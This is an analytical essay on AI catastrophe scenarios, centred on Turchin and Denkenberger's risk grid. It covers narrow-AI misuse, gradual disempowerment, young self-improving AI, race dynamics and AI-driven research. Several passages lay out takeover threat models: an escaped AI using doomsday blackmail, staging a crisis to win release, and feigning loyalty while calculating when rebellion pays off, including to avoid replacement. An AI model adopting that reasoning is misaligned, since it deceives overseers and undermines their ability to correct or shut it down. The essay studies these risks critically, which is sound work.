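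A scenario's row in the table depends on how far AI has developed, and its column on who or what contributed most to the disaster. Suppose a biohacker uses AI to calculate the most dangerous viral genomes and releases many viruses at once. The AI does one specialized job and does not improve itself, so the row is current narrow AI. The AI makes the attack easier, but the biohacker wants the deaths, so the column is human terror. Turchin and Denkenberger put "AI in dangerous biotech" in that cell.

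Suppose two states race to build swarms of cheap killer drones and end up in a global war that neither wanted. This catastrophe belongs in the robotic brains row, which includes military drones. It belongs in the many agents column because neither state intended it and restraining only one of them would not have ended the race. Turchin and Denkenberger list drone swarms only under human terror, although in their text they worry more about an arms race and accidental war than about a purely drone-based catastrophe.

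In a third scenario, an AI has escaped its makers but cannot yet defeat humanity, so it builds a doomsday weapon and threatens to use it unless people submit. By the definitions, this belongs in the hidden AI row. Because the AI chose the plan itself, the column should be non-aligned AI, or wrongly aligned AI if it means well. Turchin and Denkenberger instead put doomsday blackmail in the treacherous turn row and the column for AI aligned with malevolent people. Yet their account involves no malevolent person, and they say that even a benevolent AI might resort to such blackmail if it expected enough good to come from winning.

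Other entries are also hard to reconcile with the text. The grid attributes the use of human bodies as material to a hidden AI, but Turchin and Denkenberger discuss this as something a singleton might do, and consider it less likely than earlier writers did. They list the replacement of humanity by unconscious simulations under the absence of AI, which makes sense only if "AI" here means superhuman AI, since the simulations would themselves be human-level AI. The grid is more useful as an index of ideas than as a set of results derived from the definitions.

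### Absence of AI as a cause

The last column covers the opportunity cost of not having AI to protect people. Turchin and Denkenberger expect dangerous biotechnology to become available to thousands of potential biohackers, who could together create thousands of pathogens. Following Yudkowsky, they consider superintelligent AI humanity's best chance of controlling mature biotechnology and nanotechnology. If people delayed it for decades, perhaps out of fear, other global risks would grow. The column's entry in the singleton row is an AI that ignores humanity but forbids people to build another AI. They would then have no AI to protect them from engineered pandemics.

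The argument shows that delay adds risk, but not how much. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.3% chance of global catastrophe each year without superintelligence and 0.1% with it. A 20-year delay then adds about 4 percentage points of risk. The delay is still worthwhile if the extra time for safety research reduces the risk from superintelligence itself by more than that. Turchin and Denkenberger give no figures for either the added risk or the reduction.

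They also list the use of AI in dangerous biotechnology among the risks of the narrow stage, so by their account AI increases biological danger before it reduces it. The downside of stopping development therefore depends on when it stops. A ban imposed after AI could help biohackers, but before it could restrain them, would leave the added danger in place without the remedy. An earlier ban would also give up the remedy, but it would avoid the added danger.

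Calling these catastrophes "AI risks" stretches the term. The main contributor in the biohacker case is the biohacker, and a ban on superintelligence would be a human decision, so "no agency" describes neither case. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* had the same problem. It counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this included a nuclear war that an aligned AI would have prevented. The survey's designers replied that they had meant to include such cases but were unsure whether respondents had understood this. Another reader objected that the definition combined catastrophes from too much AI with catastrophes from too little, which call for opposite remedies. That objection also applies to a single list of AI catastrophes. The opportunity cost of delaying AI is real, but it belongs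 in the decision about whether to delay, alongside the risks of going ahead.

### Why most cells are empty

The narrow AI rows have 12 of their 20 cells filled, compared with 6 of 40 in the young AI rows and 8 of 20 in the mature AI rows. The columns for human error, terror, risk-taking, and tool and oracle AI are filled in all the narrow AI rows and empty in all later rows. The three columns for a bad relationship between AI and people are empty in the narrow AI rows.

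The definitions allow for people causing catastrophes after AI begins to improve itself, although the table seems to suggest otherwise. Suppose a doomsday cult steals a copy of a seed AI that still does what its users ask, and has it design a pandemic. The cult wants the deaths and the AI has not rebelled, so the scenario belongs under human terror in the human-level row, even though that cell is empty. A more capable assistant would probably make the attack easier.

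Turchin and Denkenberger's own text supports filling the cell, because they expect many risks of human-level AI to resemble those of narrow AI, including sophisticated viruses and faster progress in dangerous science. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* covers only existential risks that arise from human decisions about very powerful AI. One of its examples is an extinction-level war fought with AI that is aligned with its users.

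The cult could instead go in the column for AI aligned with malevolent people, but the human-level row is empty there too. Moving it would also expose a deeper problem, which is that the same human act can change columns because the AI has become more advanced. Turchin and Denkenberger say that faults in programming an AI's goals and other agential properties may count as human error, but that an AI with a model of itself and final goals of its own may count as an autonomous agent. Part of the table's pattern follows from this rule and would appear whatever the real risks were.

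The use of one iconic example per cell explains less about the empty cells, because it limits a filled cell to one scenario but does not require any cell to be empty. The more likely reason is that Turchin and Denkenberger usually enter a scenario only once, often at the stage where it first becomes possible, and do not repeat it in later rows where it could still happen. They never say whether an empty cell means that a catastrophe is impossible, unlikely or not yet described.

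Some of the empty cells are reasonable. For example, terrorists living under a singleton would have little chance of destroying civilization unless it let them. But no such power exists at the young AI stage, when states would still have nuclear weapons, companies would still take risks, and criminals would still have narrow AI.

### What "dominate" can mean

The abstract of the 2018 article contains a stronger thesis, that separate types of catastrophe "dominate" at each level of AI power. The natural reading is that one type is clearly more probable than any other at each stage, but Turchin and Denkenberger don't estimate these probabilities. They do expect AI risk as a whole to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs gain global power, which is the part of the grid with the fewest entries. That prediction compares the total risk at different stages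 and doesn't establish which type is most likely within each.

In later surveys, experts do not single out one type. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks over the next five years, each rating the risks in their own field. Their average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe if nobody took additional precautions was 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% from weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% from the centralization of power and 16.6% from competition between developers or states. The 95% confidence intervals for all four overlap.

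Saeri and colleagues used a far lower threshold for catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, than the 2018 article did. Their categories also overlap, since harm from dangerous capabilities can come from misuse, misalignment or accident. The results therefore cannot show which type is most likely to end civilization, but they do not support the idea that one type dominates at present.

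The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* used a threshold closer to that of the 2018 article. It asked 75 researchers to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". The median estimates were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". Researchers disagreed widely, and each scenario received 70% or more from at least one researcher. Neither survey asked for separate estimates at each stage of AI development, which a real test of the thesis would need.

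Counting entries in the grid does not support the thesis either. Human causes fill half of the 12 cells in the narrow AI rows. A bad relationship between AI and people is the largest group at both later stages, with four of the six cells in the young AI rows and three of the eight in the mature AI rows.

The thesis is more defensible if "dominate" means that each stage makes new kinds of catastrophe possible. An AI cannot stage a disaster to escape confinement before it has a reason to escape, and the halting of a singleton cannot cause a catastrophe until a singleton exists. This weaker claim does not require probabilities, and most of the grid fits it. It also implies that risks accumulate, so governments in a world with a hidden AI would still have to deal with biohackers and drone swarms.

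## Risks from narrow AI

A chess program can be superhuman without endangering anyone, but Turchin and Denkenberger argue that superhuman ability in other skills is more dangerous. For example, a program that was superhuman at finding flaws in software could do great damage even if it was good at nothing else and did not improve itself.

They add that methods for controlling superintelligence would probably not apply to narrow AI, because narrow AI depends mainly on people. They do not spell out the reasoning, but those methods mostly deal with an AI whose goals conflict with its owners' goals, either by giving the AI better goals or by confining it. Neither helps if the owner wants to cause harm, because an obedient AI is then a better weapon, and someone who plans to release a computer virus will not confine it.

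The argument is strongest for deliberate attacks. Careful testing can prevent accidents with both narrow AI and superintelligence, and a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, which is a kind of alignment. But such training protects people only while the developer controls the model, so it doesn't protect them from software that attackers have built themselves or stolen and altered.

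### Malware that adapts

An ordinary computer virus usually exploits a particular flaw, so it spreads only among machines that have it. Turchin and Denkenberger expected later viruses to adapt to many kinds of hardware and to use language well enough to trick people into installing them, so differences between computer systems would give less protection. The harm such a virus could do would depend on how many machines it reached and how powerful each one was. To threaten humanity, it might need to take over billions of robots, but only a few control systems for nuclear weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger thought a state might build such a virus to attack an enemy's infrastructure, and that the virus might later do damage worldwide, perhaps by accident.

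By late 2026, attackers were using AI in some of these ways. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces the findings of a longer report, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the misuse of Google's Gemini model and other companies' tools. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes the main case, an exposed server that Google's researchers found running a system called exploit_agent. The system looked for weaknesses that developers had recently fixed and attacked computers that still lacked the fix. It could do this without a hacker directing each step. The server also held data stolen from victims. Google observed a second AI system, CAIRN, in intrusions against targets including US aerospace organizations.

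Other investigators have described attacks in which AI did most or part of the work. Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER* quotes the security company Sysdig, which describes what it considers the first documented ransomware operation that a large language model ran from beginning to end. The model broke into a server on the internet, moved on to its intended target and attacked the victim's main database for extortion. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, reports an investigation by the security company Bitdefender, published in November 2026, of an attack in which a person at a keyboard did some of the work and an AI agent did the rest.

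These forensic reports cover individual operations, so they show that attackers did something at least once, but not how often it works. Google did not disclose how many organizations exploit_agent had breached. Security companies also have a commercial interest in the threat, and Google's announcement promotes its own AI defence product. Even so, the cases are good evidence that AI can carry out a long attack and adjust to what it finds.

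The reports are much weaker evidence for a global catastrophe. None describes malware spreading by itself across many kinds of device. According to John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, attackers were mostly still exploiting known flaws that nobody had fixed, "just with much greater speed and scale". Installing updates promptly would therefore stop many of these attacks, although defenders have less time to do so. Criminals who want a ransom also need victims who can pay, which gives them a reason to limit the damage.

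The AI in the JADEPUFFER case was a large language model, which is a general system, so the label "narrow" does not fit it. Such a model can do harm by being competent at every part of an attack, without being superhuman at any of them. This changes the 2018 argument, which relied on exceptional skill in a single domain. Combined attacks are also easier to imagine, because the same model might help with hacking, deception and biology. An attack like JADEPUFFER still depends on people, since somebody has to set up the agent and want the ransom.

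### Autonomous weapons

Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, asks whether swarms of small armed drones could cause human extinction. At 2018 prices, a drone for every person on Earth would have cost at least $300 billion, even if no drone ever missed and delivery cost nothing. Turchin concluded that drones did not yet pose a global risk. He then turned the usual objections into conditions under which they might:

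- General AI arrives well after narrow AI and cheap manufacturing.
- A drone costs less than about a dollar.
- Defences fall behind.
- International conflict leads states to build swarms as strategic weapons that can kill civilians.

Turchin considered extinction by drones alone "possible, but unlikely" and put the chance at about 1%, but gave no time period or calculation. If four independent conditions each had a 30% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be 0.8%. However, these conditions are not independent, because an arms race would increase production and lower prices, so the fourth condition makes the second more likely. Turchin thought drones were much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilization during a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons.

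*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* focuses more on how wars begin. It argues that some of these weapons are scalable weapons of mass destruction, and that states might be more likely to use them first, or to escalate by accident, than with existing ones. On this view, the greatest harm is a higher chance of a large war, including a nuclear war, and it far outweighs the lives saved by replacing soldiers with machines. So in both arguments, drones are mainly a danger in combination with other weapons.

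The clearest combat evidence in Turchin's article is an attack by 31 homemade drones on a Russian base in Syria. The drones cost an estimated $200 each and caused millions of dollars in damage, but the attack did not show that drones can find and choose human targets by themselves.

AI that recommends targets raises a separate problem, because an officer still approves each strike. Approval is a safeguard only if the officer has the time and information to reject a bad recommendation. Testing whether it works would require comparing the AI's recommendations with the officers' decisions and with what investigators later found at each site. The test would also need to include strikes planned without AI, since people make mistakes too. The number of AI-assisted strikes does not show whether officers can catch bad recommendations.

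### Nuclear warning and command

Decisions about nuclear weapons leave even less time for checking. Turchin and Denkenberger note that states have made almost all of these decisions in advance, because they would have to launch their weapons immediately. An alert starts a prepared chain of events, and leaders have minutes to decide. Computer errors have been a main cause of past near misses, and people have prevented war by intervening quickly, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

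Automatic retaliation would be dangerous even with a reliable warning system. Suppose the chance of a real surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and the system detects every attack but also produces one convincing false alarm every ten years. The probability that a given alarm is real is then about 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or 1%, so a machine that launched missiles at every alarm would almost always be wrong. AI could reduce this danger by analysing sensor data better, but it could also increase the danger if governments trusted it enough to remove the person who might doubt the alarm.

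Turchin and Denkenberger also describe a failure of planning, in which the sensors work but an AI adviser looks for a way to "win" a nuclear war and recommends a pre-emptive strike or blackmail. Some risks would remain even if AI were kept out of the launch decision. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI written at CSER, list six ways AI could make escalation more likely when states use it in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems. For example, a state that feared an AI-assisted cyberattack was about to disable its weapons might use them while it still could.

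### AI-aided biology

The biological argument is that AI could give one person abilities that used to require a team. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, make this argument about misuse in general and mention AI that could help design new pathogens. Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, adds that if powerful AI is widely available, it will have so many users that somebody will probably try each harmful use, even though the ability to cause a catastrophe does not always lead to one. Nuclear war, for example, has been possible for decades without happening.

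The size of the added risk depends on which obstacles AI removes. A biological attack has several stages, and all of them must succeed. If there were four, each with a 10% chance, the attack would succeed once in 10,000 attempts. If AI raised two of those chances to 50%, the attack would succeed once in 400. Even if AI made those two stages certain to succeed, the other two would limit success to once in 100. An AI can therefore greatly increase the danger without making an attack easy, and its score on a biology exam does not measure how much practical difficulty remains.

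AI might help someone develop biological weapons by making a known method easier to follow or by discovering a new one, and these two possibilities need separate evidence. Turchin and Denkenberger's example, in which narrow AI calculates the most dangerous viral genomes, is closer to discovering a new method. In September 2025, Chin wrote that there were not yet any credible claims of AI models suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons.

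That absence of public claims is only moderate evidence against the idea that AI was already supplying new methods in 2025, because developers and governments would have good reasons to keep a dangerous discovery secret. It doesn't show how much AI helps with known methods, and we can't use it to put an upper limit on AI's help in late 2026, because models have since become much better at science. A controlled trial would be more informative about help with known methods. Researchers could randomly assign people with similar training to work on a harmless laboratory task with or without AI, then compare how many in each group completed it.

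### Why one attack would probably not be enough

Turchin and Denkenberger do not think a narrow AI virus would cause an extinction-level catastrophe if it affected only one domain, such as vehicles or home electrical systems. They consider a global catastrophe possible if many viruses struck at about the same time, or if a single virus could affect almost all computers and its makers had designed it to do as much damage as possible.

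The danger also depends on how quickly such viruses appear. If they appeared gradually, antivirus companies could prepare and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems. A sudden breakthrough or a coordinated surprise attack would leave no time for either. The attacks of 2026 look more like the gradual case, since defenders have been able to study them and respond, but a sudden advance is still possible.

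Several attacks could each be terrible without together causing extinction. If *n* independent attacks each killed a fraction *f* of the people still alive, the share of humanity left would be (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Ten attacks that each killed half would leave about one person in a thousand, or roughly eight million people. To kill everyone, later attacks would have to reach the people earlier ones had missed.

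Turchin gives a reason to think this could happen in a world war, where different weapons would partly make up for each other's limits. Nuclear weapons would hit cities and bunkers, diseases could spread to remote populations, and drones could attack lightly protected or scattered targets. The 2018 definition also counts the end of civilization, which would require fewer deaths, particularly if computer-dependent infrastructure also failed.

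The concession applies only to extinction and collapse. An attack in one domain could still meet Grey and Segerie's lower threshold for a catastrophe, which is harm to about 10% of the world's population with eventual recovery.

### Decisive advantage without self-improvement

Narrow AI might also cause a catastrophe by giving its owner a decisive strategic advantage, an idea Turchin and Denkenberger credit to Sotala, Christiano and Mennen. Whatever the owner's goals, the AI could help develop new weapons, or it could plan strategy by treating world politics as a game. Turchin and Denkenberger expect this advantage to be smaller than a superintelligence's, so the owner might need to fight a war to use it.

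The case for the weapons route is stronger than the case for the strategy route. A program can learn a board game by playing millions of practice games under exact rules. Nobody knows the rules of world politics that precisely, and governments can't replay a war to test other strategies. Turchin himself later noted that an AI would need a correct model of the world to plan strategy in this way.

His 2021 article describes a more detailed scenario, in which a nuclear-armed state combines AI with mass surveillance and control of its weapons. The AI would not have to escape to gain resources, because the state would already be giving it money, hardware, data and access to weapons. It might slowly drift from what the state's leaders intend, without a treacherous turn. In a war or an arms race, it might have to make decisions too quickly to explain them to anyone.

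Turchin calls such a system "mildly superintelligent", meaning hundreds or thousands of times above human level in some abilities but not all. It belongs in this stage only because it does not improve itself. He also argues that a war between two such AIs could be a global catastrophe even if both stayed loyal to their makers. This argument is the best support for the claim that controlling an AI's goals is not enough, since both AIs would be doing what their owners wanted.

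Whether the advantage would be decisive depends on nuclear deterrence. A state with better AI could not safely conquer a rival that might still retaliate from hidden submarines. But a rival that expected to lose this protection soon might strike first. The most dangerous time could therefore be when one side seemed about to gain a decisive advantage.

### The slow route

Besides attacks, wars and accidents, Turchin and Denkenberger describe a slow decline in which the population shrinks, people matter less and human values erode. This decline might leave humanity in the position of an endangered species after about 100 years. They think it could happen if superintelligence never arrives, or if its arrival is not revolutionary.

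They compare the process to what happens to animals, which lose more from shrinking habitats and competition than from predators. Their main example is the "ascending economy", an idea from the writer Scott Alexander, in which automated companies keep trading without needing people as workers or customers. Unemployed people might also lose their sense of worth, turn to addictive drugs and entertainment developed with AI, and have fewer children. The fall in births is the weakest step in the argument, because some people would probably keep having children, and over several generations their descendants would make up a growing share of the population.

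Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain more fully how people could lose control in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI replaced most workers, companies and governments would have less reason to provide what people want. Competition would push them to make the change anyway, because those that kept people in charge would fall behind.

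Growing wealth could hide this loss of influence. In an economy with an output of 100, workers might receive 60. If output grew to 1,000 and their share fell to 10%, they would receive 100. They would be richer but control a much smaller part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Disempowerment would become absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

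Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a government using narrow AI to unite the world by force, promising to prevent other global risks. They expect the resulting dictatorship to be fragile, but Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect it to be stable. Even a totalitarian state currently needs people to staff its police and army, and those people can refuse orders or join a revolt. Automated forces and surveillance would remove much of that check, and tax revenue from AI would make the state less dependent on its citizens. Such a dictatorship might last a long time, and the danger would then be neglect or hostility towards people rather than sudden collapse.

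Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes another gradual path, the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe. The accumulative path fits the narrow stage better than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it starts from harms that present systems can already cause. Their path requires AI that can outcompete people in almost every social role, and such AI is no longer narrow even if it never improves itself.

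Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People might instead organize against AI, governments might restrict it, and countries might adopt it at different speeds. If AI's influence grew by 5% a year on its own and resistance reduced it by 6%, the influence would shrink. Jedlička also expects serious social conflict, which could change the course of events before AI became powerful enough to displace people.

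The objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable. It is less damaging to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people would not notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They answer that resistance depends on economic and political power, which people would be losing at the same time. The dispute is therefore about whether resistance would come early enough. Kulveit and colleagues suggest monitoring this by tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Their account would become more convincing if those figures rose while laws and public protest failed to slow the increase.

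## Risks from young, self-improving AI

People start all the narrow AI catastrophes by building weapons, releasing viruses or letting companies run without workers, but a young AI might start a catastrophe itself. Most earlier writers passed over this possibility because they expected the first self-improving AI to become so much stronger than everyone else that it could win with very little force. Turchin and Denkenberger ask what such an AI would do before it became that strong, while it could still lose.

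### Why a young AI might be brutal

Their argument runs as follows:

1. A young AI is too weak to use the methods of a superintelligence.
2. It has little time, because its owners or rival AIs might stop it.
3. Until it is safe, convergent instrumental goals such as survival, resources and power come before its final goal.
4. It therefore chooses the quickest method that works, even if that method is crude and kills many people.

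If this is right, an AI's final goal hardly affects its early behaviour. Turchin and Denkenberger expect a paperclip maximizer, a smile maximizer and a truly benevolent AI to act almost the same at first. Suppose an AI expects to achieve something of value *V* if it survives, and its chance of surviving is *p*. The expected value is *pV*, so raising *p* from 50% to 60% increases it by 20%, whether *V* comes from paperclips or happy people.

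A benevolent AI would also count deaths along the way as a harm. But if it just adds up harms and benefits, a large enough future benefit outweighs any number of deaths. Sacrificing eight billion people to raise its chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point would look worthwhile if success meant more than eight trillion future lives. By the same reasoning, Turchin and Denkenberger argue, doomsday blackmail could look worthwhile to a benevolent AI even if it had to carry out the threat in 99% of cases. They regard this as a special case of failed benevolence, and the risk comes more from adding up value without limit than from the AI being young.

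The crude methods attributed to a young AI are mostly the same dangers that arise at the narrow stage. A hidden AI could provoke a nuclear war, make a fairly simple biological weapon or spread a virus that attacks robots and other machines. If it could build its own nanomachines, it could probably take over without killing anyone. Its most urgent reason for causing a catastrophe would be to stop other teams from creating rival AIs in many places at once. Killing people would also remove the threat they pose, and an AI that understood human psychology poorly might kill them to make the world easier to predict.

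Turchin and Denkenberger see much less danger while the AI is still confined, although its advice could do harm. In an example from Stanisław Lem, people ask an AI to stop population growth. It separately recommends a toothpaste and a baldness treatment that are dangerous only in combination. Lem's AI is pursuing a badly chosen goal, without malice. A confined AI might also invent or stage a crisis so that its operators would release it to help.

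The argument that weakness would lead a young AI to mass killing overlooks the AI's dependence on people. An AI that cannot build nanomachines also cannot run power stations and chip factories by itself, so killing everyone would soon stop the computers it runs on. Turchin and Denkenberger recognize this dependence elsewhere in the article, suggesting that a young AI might enslave some people because it still needed their work. A young AI would therefore have reason to cause only a limited disaster, or to wait until robots could replace its human workers. A limited disaster could still end civilization if the AI misjudged its effects, which a weak AI is more likely to do.

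### Military AI as a convergent goal

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, add military power to the usual list of convergent instrumental goals, which includes survival, resources and self-improvement. They argue that an AI whose goals cover the whole Earth will come into conflict with anyone who has other plans for the planet, so it needs the means to defeat them. They define militarization broadly, as creating instruments that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, together with the strategy for using them. An AI that erased another team's hard drives would meet this definition.

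Turchin and Denkenberger list four kinds of enemy that an AI would have to overcome: its owners, who can switch it off; nation states, which have the most power in the world; other teams that may be about to create AIs; and other AIs that may already exist. They think stopping other teams would probably be more urgent than disarming states, because a rival AI might be much harder to fight than an army.

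They support the argument with historical cases in which good intentions led to war. Christians presented their faith as a religion of love, but Christian empires fought barbarians and one another. Communists wanted to improve workers' lives, but the Soviet Union ended up in a nuclear arms race. These cases show that a benevolent aim does not prevent militarization, but they are hand-picked. The campaign to eradicate smallpox also had a global goal, and it succeeded because rival states cooperated.

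The argument also depends on the AI having a very large goal. An AI that wants only to design a better battery within a week has little to gain from defeating a superpower. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that an AI with no interest in world domination would probably have little effect on world events. That is doubtful, since a state could use such an AI as a weapon, and a scientific AI could change the world without ruling it. Their better reply is that if some AIs seek military power and others do not, those that do may win.

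Even an AI with unlimited goals might not fight. Turchin and Denkenberger quote Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who argue that rational agents will trade and cooperate as long as this brings them more than taking resources by force. They also report that Pistono and Yampolskiy thought an AI would avoid building a visible arsenal because it would attract attention. Both points apply more to a young AI than to a superintelligence, because a young AI is in more danger if it is noticed and is less likely to win a fight.

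### Why a weak AI might cooperate and wait

The strongest reason to doubt that young AIs would rebel is Turchin and Denkenberger's own premise that an AI does better by collaborating with its owners than by hiding and fighting. A collaborating AI can use its owners' computers, money and legal protection. They conclude that a hard takeoff is more likely to come from an AI that collaborates, even if it rebels later. In their chapter on military AI, they expect projects that cooperate with people to outpace those that do not.

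An AI can reduce the pressure to rebel early by behaving well, because owners have little reason to switch off an AI that is useful and seems loyal. Suppose that a rebellion now has a 5% chance of success and a rebellion in two years would have a 60% chance. If *q* is the chance that the AI survives until then with its goals intact, waiting is better whenever 0.6*q* is greater than 0.05, which means whenever *q* is above about 8.3%. An early rebellion would make sense only for an AI that was almost certain to lose its later chance, for example because it knew that its owners were about to retrain it or that a rival was about to take over.

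Those situations could arise often. AI companies regularly replace their models, and a model whose goals differ from its successor's might regard replacement as defeat. But if many AIs are in that position and each has a 5% chance of success, most revolts will fail. People would then probably see failed revolts before a successful one.

A good AI might also accept constraints. Turchin and Denkenberger say it could choose a gentler way to take power, but only if this did not endanger its final success. That condition assumes the AI values success above everything else. An AI could instead refuse to kill people, whatever the benefits. It could also accept being switched off because it knew that its values might be mistaken and that its makers could not check them. Such an AI would behave very differently from a paperclip maximizer in the same danger.

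The difference would be hard to see from outside, because a paperclip maximizer waiting for a better moment would also accept constraints. Turchin and Denkenberger could add that a restrained AI might lose to an unrestrained one. How serious that problem is depends on how closely rivals follow the leader.

### How close the race would be

Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that about 100 teams are trying to build general AI, that all are within two years of each other, and that their successes will be spread evenly over that period. They conclude that the median gap between successes would be about seven days. That would often be too short for the leader to gain a decisive advantage, so several AIs would take off at once. Their chapter on military AI gives a second estimate of about eight hours, based on 1,000 teams spread over one year, though they add that most of those teams work on narrow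 AI.

Seven days is the mean gap. If *n* teams succeed at random times within *T* days, they divide the period into *n* + 1 intervals with a mean length of *T*/(*n* + 1). For 100 teams and 730 days, that is 730/101 = 7.2 days. The wait before the first success is longer than *x* days only if all *n* teams take longer than *x*, which has probability (1 − *x*/*T*)ⁿ. The gap between the winner and the runner-up follows the same distribution, as do the other intervals. Setting the probability to one half gives a median of *T*(1 − 2^(−1/*n*)), which is 5.0 days for 100 teams.

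The number of teams matters far more than the choice between mean and median:

| Teams within two years of each other | Mean gap | Median gap | Chance that the leader is more than 30 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 122 days | 95 days | 81% |
| 10 | 66 days | 49 days | 66% |
| 100 | 7 days | 5 days | 1.5% |

Turchin and Denkenberger counted about ten main players in 2018, and the 100 teams included many smaller groups. Training a leading model is now so expensive that the rows for five and ten teams are more realistic for 2026. With five teams, the leader would typically be three months ahead, so a single winner is much more plausible than the original estimate suggests.

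Whether three months is enough depends on the speed of takeoff. If AI capability doubled every month, an AI with a five-day lead would be about 12% more capable than its rival, and one with a 95-day lead would be about nine times as capable. These ratios would stay the same as long as both AIs kept doubling at that rate. Turchin and Denkenberger note that Bostrom expected the leader to pull further ahead because later improvements would be easier, whereas Yampolskiy gave reasons to think progress might slow and let rivals catch up.

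The calculation also treats the teams as independent, but they use similar chips and published methods, so a breakthrough may reach several of them together. News that one team has started may also push another to launch before it is ready. Turchin and Denkenberger compare the situation to the invention of the telephone, for which two inventors filed patents within hours of each other. Both effects shorten the gaps between teams, but secrecy and unequal access to computers could lengthen them.

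The scheme's baseline scenario, in which a desperate young AI becomes a singleton, requires both pressure on the AI and a long lead over its rivals. These two conditions are in tension. If the gaps between rivals last days, a young AI is under severe pressure from them, but a single winner is unlikely and several AIs might end up at war. If the gaps last months, one AI can win, but it has less reason to hurry. Most of the pressure would then have to come from the AI's owners, and the AI can reduce that pressure by cooperating.

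### What could slow self-improvement

A young AI also has to improve itself quickly, which might be hard partly because it takes many tests to confirm a small improvement. Suppose a new version of a program beats the old one in 51% of games. Over *n* games, chance alone makes the winning share vary by about 0.5/√*n*, so it takes about 10,000 games for the one-point advantage to be twice the random variation. An improvement half as large takes four times as many games. Finding rare but disastrous faults takes even more testing, because most tests will not trigger them.

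*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes several other obstacles to self-improvement. If a change makes a system better at chess but worse at poker, it is unclear whether the new version is an improvement. An AI would also have to test for a level of intelligence above its own, and nobody knows how to do that. Faults too small to notice might also accumulate from version to version until they cause a breakdown.

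Returns from self-improvement may also diminish. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster. If it optimized its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and after a few more rounds it would stop improving. A program can therefore improve itself repeatedly without an intelligence explosion. But this program always uses the same technique, so it is weak evidence about an AI that can invent new ones.

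Some of the objections that Yampolskiy collects are meant to show that self-improvement is impossible, and these are weaker. One is that if a program can rewrite itself into a version that solves a problem, the original could already solve it, so nothing has improved. But this counts everything a program's successors can do as something the program can already do. By the same reasoning, a child who will one day learn calculus can already do calculus. Another objection relies on a theorem that a program cannot produce a more complex program by itself, but a real AI also takes in data from the world.

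An AI that cares about its goals has a further reason to improve itself slowly, because its successor might have different ones. If each new version had a 5% chance of acquiring different goals, the probability that the original goals would survive 20 versions would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A cautious AI would therefore face its own version of the alignment problem and might prefer small changes. Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI that is competing with others to improve itself faster despite the risk. The winning AI would then be more likely to have different goals from the AI that started, and perhaps from any AI that people had tested.

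Research from 2026 supports the emphasis on testing. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that progress in every area is limited by the method used to judge whether a change is an improvement. Systems that train on their own output improve where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and do worse elsewhere. Nearly all the papers study improvement against a fixed standard, with people auditing the results. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) similarly reports that 69% of 45 self-improving systems relied on a target that a machine could check, such as a set of software tests.

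*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter standard, requiring the system to improve its own ability to improve, and concludes that no deployed system has convincingly met it. However, these surveys mostly cover published research, and Chen and colleagues point out that the most advanced work takes place inside companies that publish only part of it.

### AI-driven AI research in 2025 and 2026

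Some of these companies have begun to release figures on how much they use AI to write code. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

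Controlled tests give a better idea of what the models can do. Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Real training runs would not speed up by the same factor, because the test measures skill at a well-defined task and the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement.

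Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open research problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

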